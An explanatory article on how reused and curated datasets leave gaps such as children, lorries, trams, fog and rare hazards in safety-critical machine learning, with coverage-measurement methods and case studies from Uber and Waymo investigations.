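# Off-the-shelf and curated datasets in safety-critical machine learning: missing cases, bias and inherited errors

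## What is an off-the-shelf dataset, and why does its origin matter for safety?

An off-the-shelf dataset is a collection of recorded examples, such as street photographs or hospital scans, reused by people who did not collect it or set its requirements. Such datasets are common in machine learning, in which a program works out rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Universities and companies publish them, and some models trained on them are used in cars, trains and hospitals, where a mistake can hurt someone. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the United States' scientific academies, calls a system safety-critical if its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment, and gives aircraft flight controls, train brakes and ventilators as examples. The committee also observes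 that many machine learning projects rely on data from another project instead of collecting training data systematically, which makes it hard to say what the data cover.

### How a model learns from examples

Most systems that recognise things in images use supervised learning. Developers start with n pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is its label, the correct answer, which usually comes from a person. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe training as a search for a function h that approximates f, the unknown function that links each input to its correct output, y = f(x). For one frame of high-definition video, x is a list of more than six million numbers (1920 × 1080 pixels in three colours), and y might be the words "stop sign" with the corners of a box around the sign.

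The search works by adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to lower a loss. The loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training examples. In its simplest form it is an average:

L(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(h(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ measures the error on a single example, and the sum includes only examples in the dataset. Suppose no picture in a driving dataset shows a wheelchair user. Two models that agree on every picture and differ only in how they treat wheelchair users have the same loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor the safer model. The problem is similar but milder when cases are rare. If one picture in 10,000 shows wheelchair users, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, missing them all adds only 0.0001 to a model's loss.

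Conventional software has a written specification, and a reviewer can read it and ask what happens to wheelchair users. For a learned component, as the National Academies put it, the specification is the set of training examples, and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The model still produces an answer for cases the examples omit. Its developers then rely on the assumption that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels, which is called smoothness. This assumption is reasonable for a slightly darker street, but it gives little reason to trust the model's answer in fog if every training picture shows clear air.

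### From a hazard to a safety requirement

Safety engineers start with the harm a system could cause. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk depends on how often the harm occurs and how severe it is. Engineers, regulators and the public decide how much risk to tolerate, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below that level. To keep it there, engineers derive safety requirements, which state what each part of the system must do to control the hazards. This analysis applies only to the system's operational domain, the conditions in which it has to work once deployed. In driving, this is usually called the operational design domain, or ODD. One car's ODD might be motorways in daytime and good weather.

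Paterson and colleagues work through an example of a car that must obey stop signs on British roads. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and enters a junction at speed. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They also estimate how many stop signs the car will meet over that distance, which lets them calculate an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the engineers can then work out how many frames the detector has to get right. How early it has to do so depends on how well the car brakes on a bad road surface. The resulting requirement is that the detector find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Another requirement keeps false detections below 1% per frame, because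 needless braking could cause a rear-end collision.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds. At 30 frames a second, its camera records some 170 frames, of which the detector may miss eight or nine. Scattered misses do little harm, since the car's decision software draws on many frames. But if engineers read the 95% as an average over a test set, a detector also passes when it misses every frame of one sign in twenty, such as all the signs in fog. To guard against this, Paterson and colleagues also require the detector to maintain its performance across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. Engineers cannot check its performance in fog using a test set that contains no foggy images.

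Developers then have to convince others that the system meets its requirements, and in many industries they do this by writing a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. AMLAS is the University of York's process for building such an argument for a learned component, and the data are part of the evidence.

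### Training, test and verification data

A model can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so developers hold some data back. Paterson and colleagues use three separate sets. Development data contain the training examples and a portion for tuning the model. The same developers use internal test data to compare finished candidates. Verification data stay hidden from the developers until they consider a model fit for release, and are then used to test whether it meets its safety requirements.

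Verification data are kept from developers because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, developers who know a failing example can add it to the training set and find a model that avoids that one failure, while the general class of failure remains. Unlike development data, verification data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light, so they need not be balanced or complete. A public dataset is poorly suited to verification because nobody assembled it to find failures in the developers' particular system, and the developers can download it unless its publisher withholds the test portion.

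### Where the data come from

Some developers collect data for the system they are building. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes two large cases: Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving data by early 2026, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, draws on more than 100 million autonomous miles. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) notes that data from the planned system in operational use are relevant by definition, but that collecting them this way is unlikely to be a practical means of getting all the data a developer needs. One difficulty is that the system needs data before anyone can let it operate.

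Other teams use a public dataset unchanged, such as the Waymo Open Dataset, a well-known set of sensor recordings that Waymo collected with its own vehicles and released for research. The same files become off-the-shelf data when a lorry maker downloads them for its own use. The recordings then come from cameras at a different height than those on the lorries, and from cities where the lorries may never drive.

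Other collections combine several sources. UniOcc, which Abbaspour and colleagues cite, converts data from multiple real and simulated driving datasets into a common format so that researchers can test models across all of them. This is a form of curation, which covers the choices made in selecting, filtering, merging, balancing, labelling and splitting raw recordings to produce a dataset. Every public dataset involves some curation, but the user of a merged collection is at least two steps removed from the vehicles that made the recordings, and merged collections can themselves become part of new ones.

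### Why teams reuse data

The first reason to use an off-the-shelf dataset is cost. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a team that needs video of pedestrians at road crossings, which is expensive to gather and process. A public dataset called JAAD already provides such video, with extensive labels and people in a wide range of poses. But JAAD covers a limited range of crossing types, so the team may have to justify using it for the place where the system will run.

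Labelling medical data also requires scarce expertise. Only a clinician can say what a retinal scan shows, and if a system has to mark suspicious regions, a clinician must outline each one in the data. Hawkins and colleagues describe a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retinal specialists labelled scans first by majority vote, then by discussing each disagreement until they settled it. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels. Few development teams can afford that much of three specialists' time. Patient records are also confidential, so a dataset that a hospital has already stripped of names and cleared for release saves later teams a long approval process.

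Another reason to use an off-the-shelf dataset is that two groups that test their models on the same images can compare results directly, which they cannot do if each uses private data.

### A benchmark answers a different question

A benchmark is a dataset that a research field shares for comparing algorithms, together with a task and a way of scoring it. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) says that benchmarks in scientific machine learning are meant to guide algorithm development, enable fair comparison and make results reproducible. ImageNet, a large set of photographs each labelled with the object it shows, served these purposes in image recognition, and the National Academies credit it with spurring the development of the deep learning methods that transformed the field.

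A benchmark can serve these purposes even when its scores do not carry over to new data. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems, describes a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues recreated the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. The models kept their ranking on the new images, but their accuracy scores changed, and the differences for individual models were large. The ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two models, but a safety engineer needs the score itself to hold for the roads or patients where the system will be used.

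*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) expresses the missing step as a formula, M(F) ∧ A → I. M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the assumptions, including how the test cases were sampled, and I is a conclusion about how the models will perform on the wider problem. The scores support the conclusion only together with the assumptions. Someone who reuses a dataset can get M(F) with little effort but has to establish A again for a new operational domain, often without a record of how the original team chose its samples.

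The two fields also have different standards for good performance. The National Academies compare the best ImageNet accuracy they cite, 97.0%, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which they describe as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. An accuracy of 97.0% means an error rate of 0.03, which is 30 million times higher than that baseline. The comparison is rough because ImageNet counts errors per photograph, while safety standards commonly count dangerous failures per hour. The National Academies committee does not expect better learning alone to close the gap, and looks to safeguards around the model, such as radar or a reliable measure of the model's own uncertainty.

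Another weakness of plain accuracy for safety work is that it counts all mistakes equally. Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph. The National Academies would like public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each, but they found few public datasets of any kind for safety-critical uses. Public driving data are plentiful, but Abbaspour and colleagues find that most of the literature in that field covers scale, sensor types and benchmark tasks, with little on safety assurance.

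### Four properties to judge a dataset by

According to the National Academies, machine learning practitioners usually assume that the data already exist. Safety engineers instead begin with data requirements, which are checkable statements of what the data must contain for the system to meet its safety requirements. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues proposed four properties that data for such systems should have, and the data requirements in the York guidance are based on them.

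Relevance is how well the data match the behaviour that the system should show in its operational domain. A dataset with only German road signs is not relevant to a system for British roads.

Completeness concerns how the samples are spread across the domain, including combinations of features. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of an image set in which the type of animal is correlated with the background. The National Academies mention a system meant to tell bears from dogs that relied on snow as evidence for a bear. Such a system needs images of bears on grass and dogs in snow. Ashmore and colleagues also distinguish the inputs a model could accept, I, from the smaller set it may meet in its operational domain, O, and the set that reaches it when another part of the system fails, F. A fly on the camera lens belongs in O, and a cracked lens belongs in F. A dataset can cover either O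 or F well without covering the other at all.

Balance is how evenly classes and features occur within the dataset. If a model should work for people of all ages and nearly all the data come from people between 20 and 40, as can happen with volunteers, the data are unbalanced. A dataset with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients can still be unbalanced by sex. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

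Accuracy is how faithfully the samples and labels reflect the real world, so both sensor errors and labelling errors reduce it. Some samples have no obviously correct label. For example, two annotators may well disagree about whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

A dataset can have one of these properties and lack another. A thousand correctly labelled photographs of each British road sign, all taken on dry summer afternoons, would be relevant, accurate and balanced by class, but badly incomplete for a car that drives in winter. Fog would be a missing case, which is a situation within the operational domain that the dataset does not contain, or contains too rarely for a model to learn it or be tested on it.

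Paterson and colleagues describe adapting an existing dataset to the requirements of a stop-sign detector. The detector needs images like those from the car's own camera, signs from British roads, boxes that enclose the whole stop sign, equal numbers of every sign in the highway code, and examples of each viable combination of weather, light and obstruction. The existing images were taken in Germany with a different camera. They accept the camera because its resolution is identical and its performance comparable, and they have someone remove the signs that do not apply in Britain. They merge certain wildlife warnings into one class because each is too rare, and they discard surplus speed-limit signs. Heavy rain is also too rare, so they add synthetic images of it.

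Each repair has limits. With the wildlife warnings merged into one class, the detector can no longer tell them apart, and some of its training images of heavy rain are now artificial. Removing German signs makes the remaining images more relevant, but doesn't add the British signs that German roads lack.

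## Which situations do public datasets leave out, and why?

German road datasets lack British signs because they were recorded only in Germany. Other missing cases have causes that are harder to see in the files, and the cause determines what a developer can do about them. For example, more ordinary driving will eventually capture a rare event, but not a group of people whom the recording rules exclude.

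### How situations go missing

The simplest reason a dataset leaves out a situation is that the situation is rare. Suppose a situation arises on average once in 100,000 miles, and a team records 10,000 miles. If the situation is equally likely in every mile, the probability that the team never records it is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 0.90.

Even large datasets contain very few examples of some things. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company built with a labelling firm, for systems that monitor the track ahead of a train. Only 225 of its 7,052,055 labels, about one in 31,000, mark a wheelchair, and all 225 come from recordings by one of the two vehicles used. Annotators marked objects in laser scans, and software copied the marks onto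 images from the other sensors, so one wheelchair can account for many labels and the 225 may represent only a few people.

Some events are too dangerous to record. The developer of a driverless train needs pictures of people on the track, but cannot send people to stand in front of a moving train. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) point out in *RailGoerl24* that earlier open datasets did not contain cases such as a person lying on the rails.

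Teams also record where and when it is convenient. The Deutsche Bahn recordings come from Hamburg and Berlin, and most of the footage came from a commuter train running along 23 km of a single line in Hamburg. The seven million labels describe only 88.2 minutes of recording, so the label count greatly overstates how many different scenes a model can learn from. Driving datasets are also spread unevenly across countries. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) cites a survey of 191 driving datasets in which 48 came from Europe, 24 of them from Germany, and 40 came from the United States.

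Sensor position also matters. Kroth and colleagues warn that algorithms trained on car data may transfer poorly to lorries and trams, whose cameras can sit higher. A camera at the top of a cab looks down on a nearby cyclist whom a car's camera would see from the side.

Collectors sometimes exclude a group on purpose. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) note in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data points to growing age bias* that UK Biobank, a large British research collection, takes no children. From 2012 to 2022, a long-running competition for outlining brain tumours in scans also covered only adults. An exclusion can also start in a safety rule. The European rules that Tagiew and colleagues cite for assessing driverless trains consider only accidents, so the safety requirements leave out people who enter the track with suicidal intent. A detector has to find these people too,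 and a camera cannot distinguish them from other people on the track.

Finally, the world can change after the recording. A street dataset from before electric scooters became common contains few or none of them. There is little evidence on this cause. Kroth and colleagues excluded all driving datasets from before 2020 because they might be outdated, but did not measure how much had changed. Roadworks cause the same problem within weeks, and Kroth and colleagues find that datasets seldom label them.

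### Children in medical images

Only 17% of the medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are labeled for use in children. Erdman and colleagues suspected that a shortage of data was partly responsible. They reviewed 180 public datasets of X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images and retinal photographs from online collections, machine learning competitions, benchmarks and a list of the most cited datasets. Six covered only children, and another 25 covered both children and adults.

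Erdman and colleagues could count the patients aged 17 or under in 117 of the datasets. Children made up 4,558 of 489,743 patients, or 0.93%. By comparison, they accounted for about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US health systems in 2016. The comparison is loose because one figure counts patients and the other counts examinations, and many of the datasets come from other countries. Older adults have more cancer scans, but removing the cancer datasets raised the children's share only to 1.1%.

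The gap between the numbers of adult and children's images varies widely by image type. For every child's image, the datasets had about six adult images in ultrasound, 47 in X-ray, 302 in CT and 2,456 in retinal photography. Some of this gap exists because adults have more cancer screening and doctors try to spare children radiation. The children's images also come from very few sources. One dataset supplied all the children's ultrasound images, and another supplied 70% of their X-rays. That X-ray dataset shows hands and is meant for estimating bone age, so it is of little use for building a system that reads chest X-rays.

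Consent and access rules keep more children's records out of public datasets. The survey covered only data that anyone can download without permission, which ruled out most of the children's cancer datasets in The Cancer Imaging Archive, a major American collection. A developer who applies for access can find more children's records than the survey did. However, most researchers seem to start with public data. Erdman and colleagues examined 46 papers from a medical imaging conference and found that 37 used public datasets, but only one of those dealt directly with children. The gap can also spread to newer datasets, because 16 of the 180 datasets re-release images from older public ones.

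Erdman and colleagues tested whether the gap affects a model's answers in an experiment on cardiomegaly, an abnormally enlarged heart. Doctors assess heart size on an X-ray with the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Healthy children have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do, so doctors accept a higher ratio in a child. A model trained on adults has no examples to learn this from.

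The team trained the same type of neural network separately on four datasets of mostly adult chest X-rays, from hospitals in Vietnam, Spain and the United States. Such a network produces a probability, and its developers have to choose the threshold above which they treat the result as a positive. For each model, Erdman and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest value of Youden's J on separate calibration data:

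J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model flags, and specificity is the share of normal hearts that it leaves unflagged. J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for guessing. The team then ran the four models on X-rays of healthy adults and of healthy children aged 10 or under from a children's hospital in Vietnam. Every positive in these groups was therefore a false alarm.

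False alarms showed no consistent relation to age among the adults, but all four models gave more false alarms the younger a child was. After the team put the four models' rates on a common scale, the correlation between age and false alarm rate was r = −0.928. An r of −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a falling straight line, whether steep or shallow.

Children's X-rays often have lower contrast than adults' because radiographers use a smaller dose of radiation. Erdman and colleagues therefore tried histogram matching, which corrects for differences in contrast, but the false alarm rates for younger children remained high. Differences between hospitals cannot easily explain the trend either, since it appears among children from one hospital. Heart size is the most plausible cause, although the experiment did not isolate it. The children were all healthy, so the experiment also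 could not measure how often the models would miss an enlarged heart.

A developer could easily overlook this failure. In a test set where children make up 0.93% of the healthy patients, a false alarm for every child would add less than one percentage point to the overall false-alarm rate.

### Lorries and trams in cities

A similar mismatch arises when developers reuse data from passenger cars for other vehicles. Kroth and colleagues compared the main public driving datasets with the needs of lorries and trams in urban traffic. The longest dataset they discuss, about 1,700 hours of recordings published by the chip maker NVIDIA, comes from cars. The first public dataset recorded from a lorry, TruckScenes, came out in 2025 and consists mainly of trips between freight hubs, with a few urban scenes. TruckDrive followed in 2026 and covers American highways. Kroth and colleagues found no large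 public dataset for city buses.

Rail datasets are of limited use for trams because most come from trains, whose tracks are usually closed to other traffic, while trams share the street with cars and cyclists. The older RailSem19 dataset includes tram scenes, but its images come from internet videos. Kroth and colleagues know of only one public dataset made specifically for trams in complex city traffic, and it dates from 2025.

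Kroth and colleagues measured part of the gap by comparing two datasets with the area around Darmstadt, the German city where they are collecting their own data. The datasets were TruckScenes, recorded in Bavaria, and nuScenes, a widely used car dataset from Boston and Singapore. The researchers looked up the datasets' GPS positions in OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain, and searched the same map for everything a lorry could reach within 10 km of Darmstadt's centre. The nuScenes routes included four roundabouts and the TruckScenes routes ten, while the area around Darmstadt has 33. Small roundabouts are hard for lorries because they leave little room beside the kerb and the trailer takes a different path from the cab.

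The search also turned up 49 tram crossings and several junctions where, according to the map, both roads are about 2.5 metres wide. A lorry in Europe can be about 2.55 metres wide. Existing datasets mostly leave out low bridges, underpasses and overhanging branches, and a team recording from a car has little reason to look for them.

These figures show where to look for missing cases, but not how badly a detector would perform there, because Kroth and colleagues did not train or test a model. Their comparison also favours Darmstadt, because it compares roads that vehicles drove with all the roads that a lorry could drive. A map lists only fixed features, so it has no entry for a cyclist who rides up beside a turning lorry. A team can record that only if it happens to be there.

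Lorries and trams can share some of the new data. A lorry with high-mounted cameras can record streets with embedded rails and crossings where trams meet traffic. But it usually cannot enter the pedestrian zones that trams run through every day, where they encounter the most people on foot.

### Searching, staging and simulating

Developers with a large store of recordings can search it for rare situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset this way. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, leaving some 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the original distance. That share covers all the selected situations together, so each particular kind is rarer still. The finished dataset has 4,021 segments, each about 20 seconds long, with scenes such as a flock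 of birds on the road and a falling scooter.

The search can only find what its rules cover. Waymo sorted the recordings into 11 categories, including cyclists, construction, debris on the road and a catch-all for other cases. The rules depend on labels that Waymo's own software attached to the objects it detected. If the software missed an unusual object, a rule that relied on that object's label would miss the scene, and the reviewers would never receive it. For one category, staff used Google's Gemini model to look for particular objects, which someone still had to think of beforehand.

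Training on these scenes helped a little. Xu and colleagues asked human raters to score possible paths for the car from 0 to 10, and gave a model a high score if its own path was close to a highly rated one. On an internal test of similar rare situations, training on WOD-E2E raised a baseline model's average score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding images from more cameras raised it by about the same amount again, to 7.30. The test cannot measure how the model would handle kinds of situations that the search missed.

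Waymo has replaced the city names in WOD-E2E with letters, so developers who reuse the dataset cannot check whether its roads resemble those in their own operational domain. Because the scenes were selected for their rarity, developers also cannot use the number of scenes of each kind to estimate how often that kind occurs on the road.

Researchers can stage events that they cannot wait for or allow to happen. Tagiew and colleagues hired a railway test centre in Görlitz, Germany, and filmed amateur actors on and near the track. The actors ranged from children to elderly people and included a pregnant woman and people with walking difficulties. Some wore warning jackets, one wore a kangaroo costume, and some lay on the rails. The resulting dataset, RailGoerl24, has 12,205 images with 33,556 boxes drawn around people.

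The train always moved away from the actors to protect them. The individual images are still useful for training a detector that examines one frame at a time, but Tagiew and colleagues acknowledge that the sequences do not suit a system that relies on how a scene changes as a train moves forward. Playing the video backwards would make the train appear to approach, but the people would also walk backwards. Staging the scenes filled one gap, but the team recorded everything on one day, 24 April 2024, and included no night scenes, so the usual gaps in season and light remain.

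A simulation can show what staging can't, such as a train heading straight for a child. Diotallevi and colleagues list one simulated railway dataset, SynDRA, with 6,572 images. Its labels are precise to the pixel because the program that draws each object can also record its position. Its makers can add new scenarios but, as with staging, only ones they think of.

Simulated images also look different from real ones, and results from Waymo's public competition suggest that this may limit their value for training. One entry, DiffusionLTF, was trained on WOD-E2E, two other collections, and images from the driving simulator CARLA. It belongs to a family of models that generate a path by gradually refining random noise. Xu and colleagues report that extra data improved such models only slightly, and suggest that the sources looked too different from one another. Extra data helped some models built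 on large language models considerably more. Since CARLA was only one of several added sources, the comparison does not isolate the effect of simulated images.

### What investigations of failures have found

Accident investigators have come close to linking a death to a missing case. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, found that the system's design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

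The Uber car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it switched, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It did not treat the situation as an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The designers had not accounted for a foreseeable situation, but the NTSB did not find that it was missing from the training data.

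Companies with huge fleets of their own also meet situations that their cars handle badly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's fleet was adding about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to the document that opened the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

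Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The system already had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software sometimes calculated that the stationary car was blocking a school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and reported that all of them had the corrected software by 17 November 2025.

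The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The immediate mistake was the assistant's, although a system that recognised the signals with confidence might not have needed remote help.

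In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's correction had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, Bot Mutiny reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The NTSB, which began its investigation in January 2026, has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

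Missing data may still have played a part. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo said it had worked with the Austin school district to collect data on various light patterns and conditions, which suggests that the company saw some value in having more examples. But Waymo also told CBS News that its cars safely pass through thousands of encounters with school buses every week, so stopped school buses in general are unlikely to be rare in its recordings. Any gap would have to involve particular buses, lights or traffic situations.

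A later recall covered Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Construction was already a category in WOD-E2E, so Waymo had been searching its logs for such scenes before the recall.

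### Restricting where the system operates

When developers cannot fill a gap quickly, they can take the situation out of the operational domain. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, calls this an interim remedy while the company develops a final one. The interim remedy depends on predicting where floods will occur, because a car that reaches unexpected water could still drive into it.

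The medical equivalent is to label a product for adults only. This gives weaker protection, because a label does not physically prevent anyone from using the product on a child. Erdman and colleagues expect some doctors to use adult products on children when no system designed for children exists, as they already do with drugs and other devices.

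## How can an engineer find and estimate what a dataset has never contained?

Keeping a car off roads that might flood, or a medical product away from children, addresses only known gaps in the dataset. To find unknown gaps, engineers can list the conditions in the operational domain and check which combinations the dataset lacks. They can also use counts of the cases in the dataset to estimate how much it has missed, but this estimate doesn't identify what to collect.

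### Dividing the domain into cells

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the listing with a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes. They divide the time of day into seven levels, from early morning to night. Weather also has seven levels: clear, and light or heavy rain, fog and snow. Occlusion, the share of the sign that something hides, has eight levels from 0 to 70%. One sign class combined with one level of each condition makes a cell, and the number of cells is

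43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

The engineer assigns every image to its cell, counts the images in each cell and lists the empty cells. An empty cell might be the one for a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have empty cells, but expect developers to explain why those gaps do not undermine the system's safety.

The choice of levels affects the result. If the grid had a single level for rain, a dataset with only drizzle would fill that level. Finer levels reveal more gaps but increase the number of cells. Adding five levels of dirt on the lens would raise the total to 84,280. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) describes driving situations with yes-or-no features, such as whether a pedestrian is crossing. With n independent features there are 2ⁿ possible situations, so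 20 features give more than a million.

Engineers also need to know the conditions in which each image was taken. Kroth and colleagues find that driving datasets label road users well but give at best a general indication of the weather. If the files include positions and times, an engineer can look up the past weather in Open-Meteo, a service that estimates it from meteorological models. The estimate may differ from the actual weather on a particular street.

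Parthasarathy and Johansson (2020), in *Does the dataset meet your expectations?*, propose a method for images without such labels. The engineer specifies the range of conditions the dataset should cover, simulates images across that range, and runs them through a classifier trained on the dataset. Low confidence suggests that the dataset lacks similar images. In a trial with drawings of circles and squares, the best classifiers separated missing combinations of size, position and brightness from those in the dataset with a score of about 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Street scenes would be harder, because a classifier might have low confidence on a simulated street simply because it looks artificial.

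### How empty a large dataset can be

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects the test data for a learned component to cover its whole operational domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to measure this coverage for VerticalCAS, a system under development that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Their grid had 192,000 cells, made from 100 levels of relative altitude, 32 levels of the aircraft's own climb rate and 60 levels of time to closest approach. The 1.97 million rows of data they had from earlier work filled only 6,455 cells, or 3.36%.

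The team then removed cells that could not lead to a collision. For example, an aircraft climbing at the maximum rate of 3,200 feet a minute gains about 533 feet in ten seconds, so it cannot reach an aircraft flying level 1,000 feet above it if the two will pass in ten seconds. The team also removed cells in which the two aircraft were already moving apart. This left 76,416 cells, of which the data filled 2,001, or 2.62%. The removed cells included more than two-thirds of those the data had filled.

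Coverage was low because nobody had designed the original simulations to fill the grid. The analysis lists the empty cells, and the team can create a new simulation for each one. Someone who reuses recorded data gets the same kind of list but has to find or stage the missing situations.

The team gave the other aircraft's climb rate only one value in the grid, because that aircraft flew level in all the scenarios they considered. The stated domain includes aircraft that climb and descend, so the grid cannot show that such encounters are missing. Stefani and colleagues also caution that a single data point is enough to fill a cell, and that a filled cell does not mean the system behaved correctly there.

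*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) recommends checking how the data are spread across the domain before checking combinations of conditions. Any data that engineers add to correct the spread will also change which combinations are present.

### Checking pairs and triples

When full coverage is impossible, testers can check smaller combinations. The road-sign grid has four dimensions, counting the sign class, and these form six pairs, such as weather with occlusion. The number of pairs of levels is

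(43 × 7) + (43 × 7) + (43 × 8) + (7 × 7) + (7 × 8) + (7 × 8) = 1,107

Each image contains six of these pairs. Every pairing of a sign class with an occlusion level needs its own image, so covering all the pairs takes at least 43 × 8 = 344 images, and a well-chosen set of 344 is enough. Covering all 7,315 triples takes at least 2,408 images. Testers use the term "covering array" for a set that contains every combination of a given size. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which 9 of 34 valid test cases cover all the valid pairs.

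The case for checking pairs comes from conventional software, where interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures, according to *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022). *TestifAI* (2026) makes clear that this is an assumption for learned models. A detector may handle fog and half-hidden signs separately but fail on a half-hidden sign in fog. Checking pairs would show whether the data include that combination, but not whether they include the case that Hawkins and colleagues describe, in which a car uses its high beams in fog on a rainy day, with ice on the road and a vehicle approaching on the wrong side. A dataset could contain every pair of these conditions without containing all of them together.

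Cody and colleagues define the coverage of a dataset D for combinations of t conditions as

CCₜ(D) = (number of valid t-way combinations in D) / (number of all valid t-way combinations)

A road-sign dataset with 900 of the 1,107 pairs would have a pairwise coverage of 0.81. Another formula compares two datasets, S for training and T for testing or operation:

SDCCₜ(T, S) = (number of combinations in T but not in S) / (number of combinations in T)

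A value of 0 means the training data contain every combination in T, and 1 means they contain none. A developer with a small sample of recordings from the real operational domain can use this formula to see which combinations in the sample are missing from a public dataset.

Cody and colleagues tested whether missing pairs predict errors. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by its digit, whether the digit has a closed loop, its average brightness, and its position on a map that another network had made by placing similar images close together. An image counted as uncovered if at least one of the six pairs of these values was absent from the upright images. At 30 degrees, the network read 76% of the covered images correctly and 51% of the uncovered ones. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and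 18%.

The network misread images with missing pairs more often, but it also misread about half of the covered images at 45 degrees, compared with 1% of upright digits. In initial experiments without the map, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotating a digit hardly changes its brightness or its loops. A coverage figure is therefore useful only if the chosen dimensions include whatever makes an image difficult.

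### Adding conditions from hazard analysis

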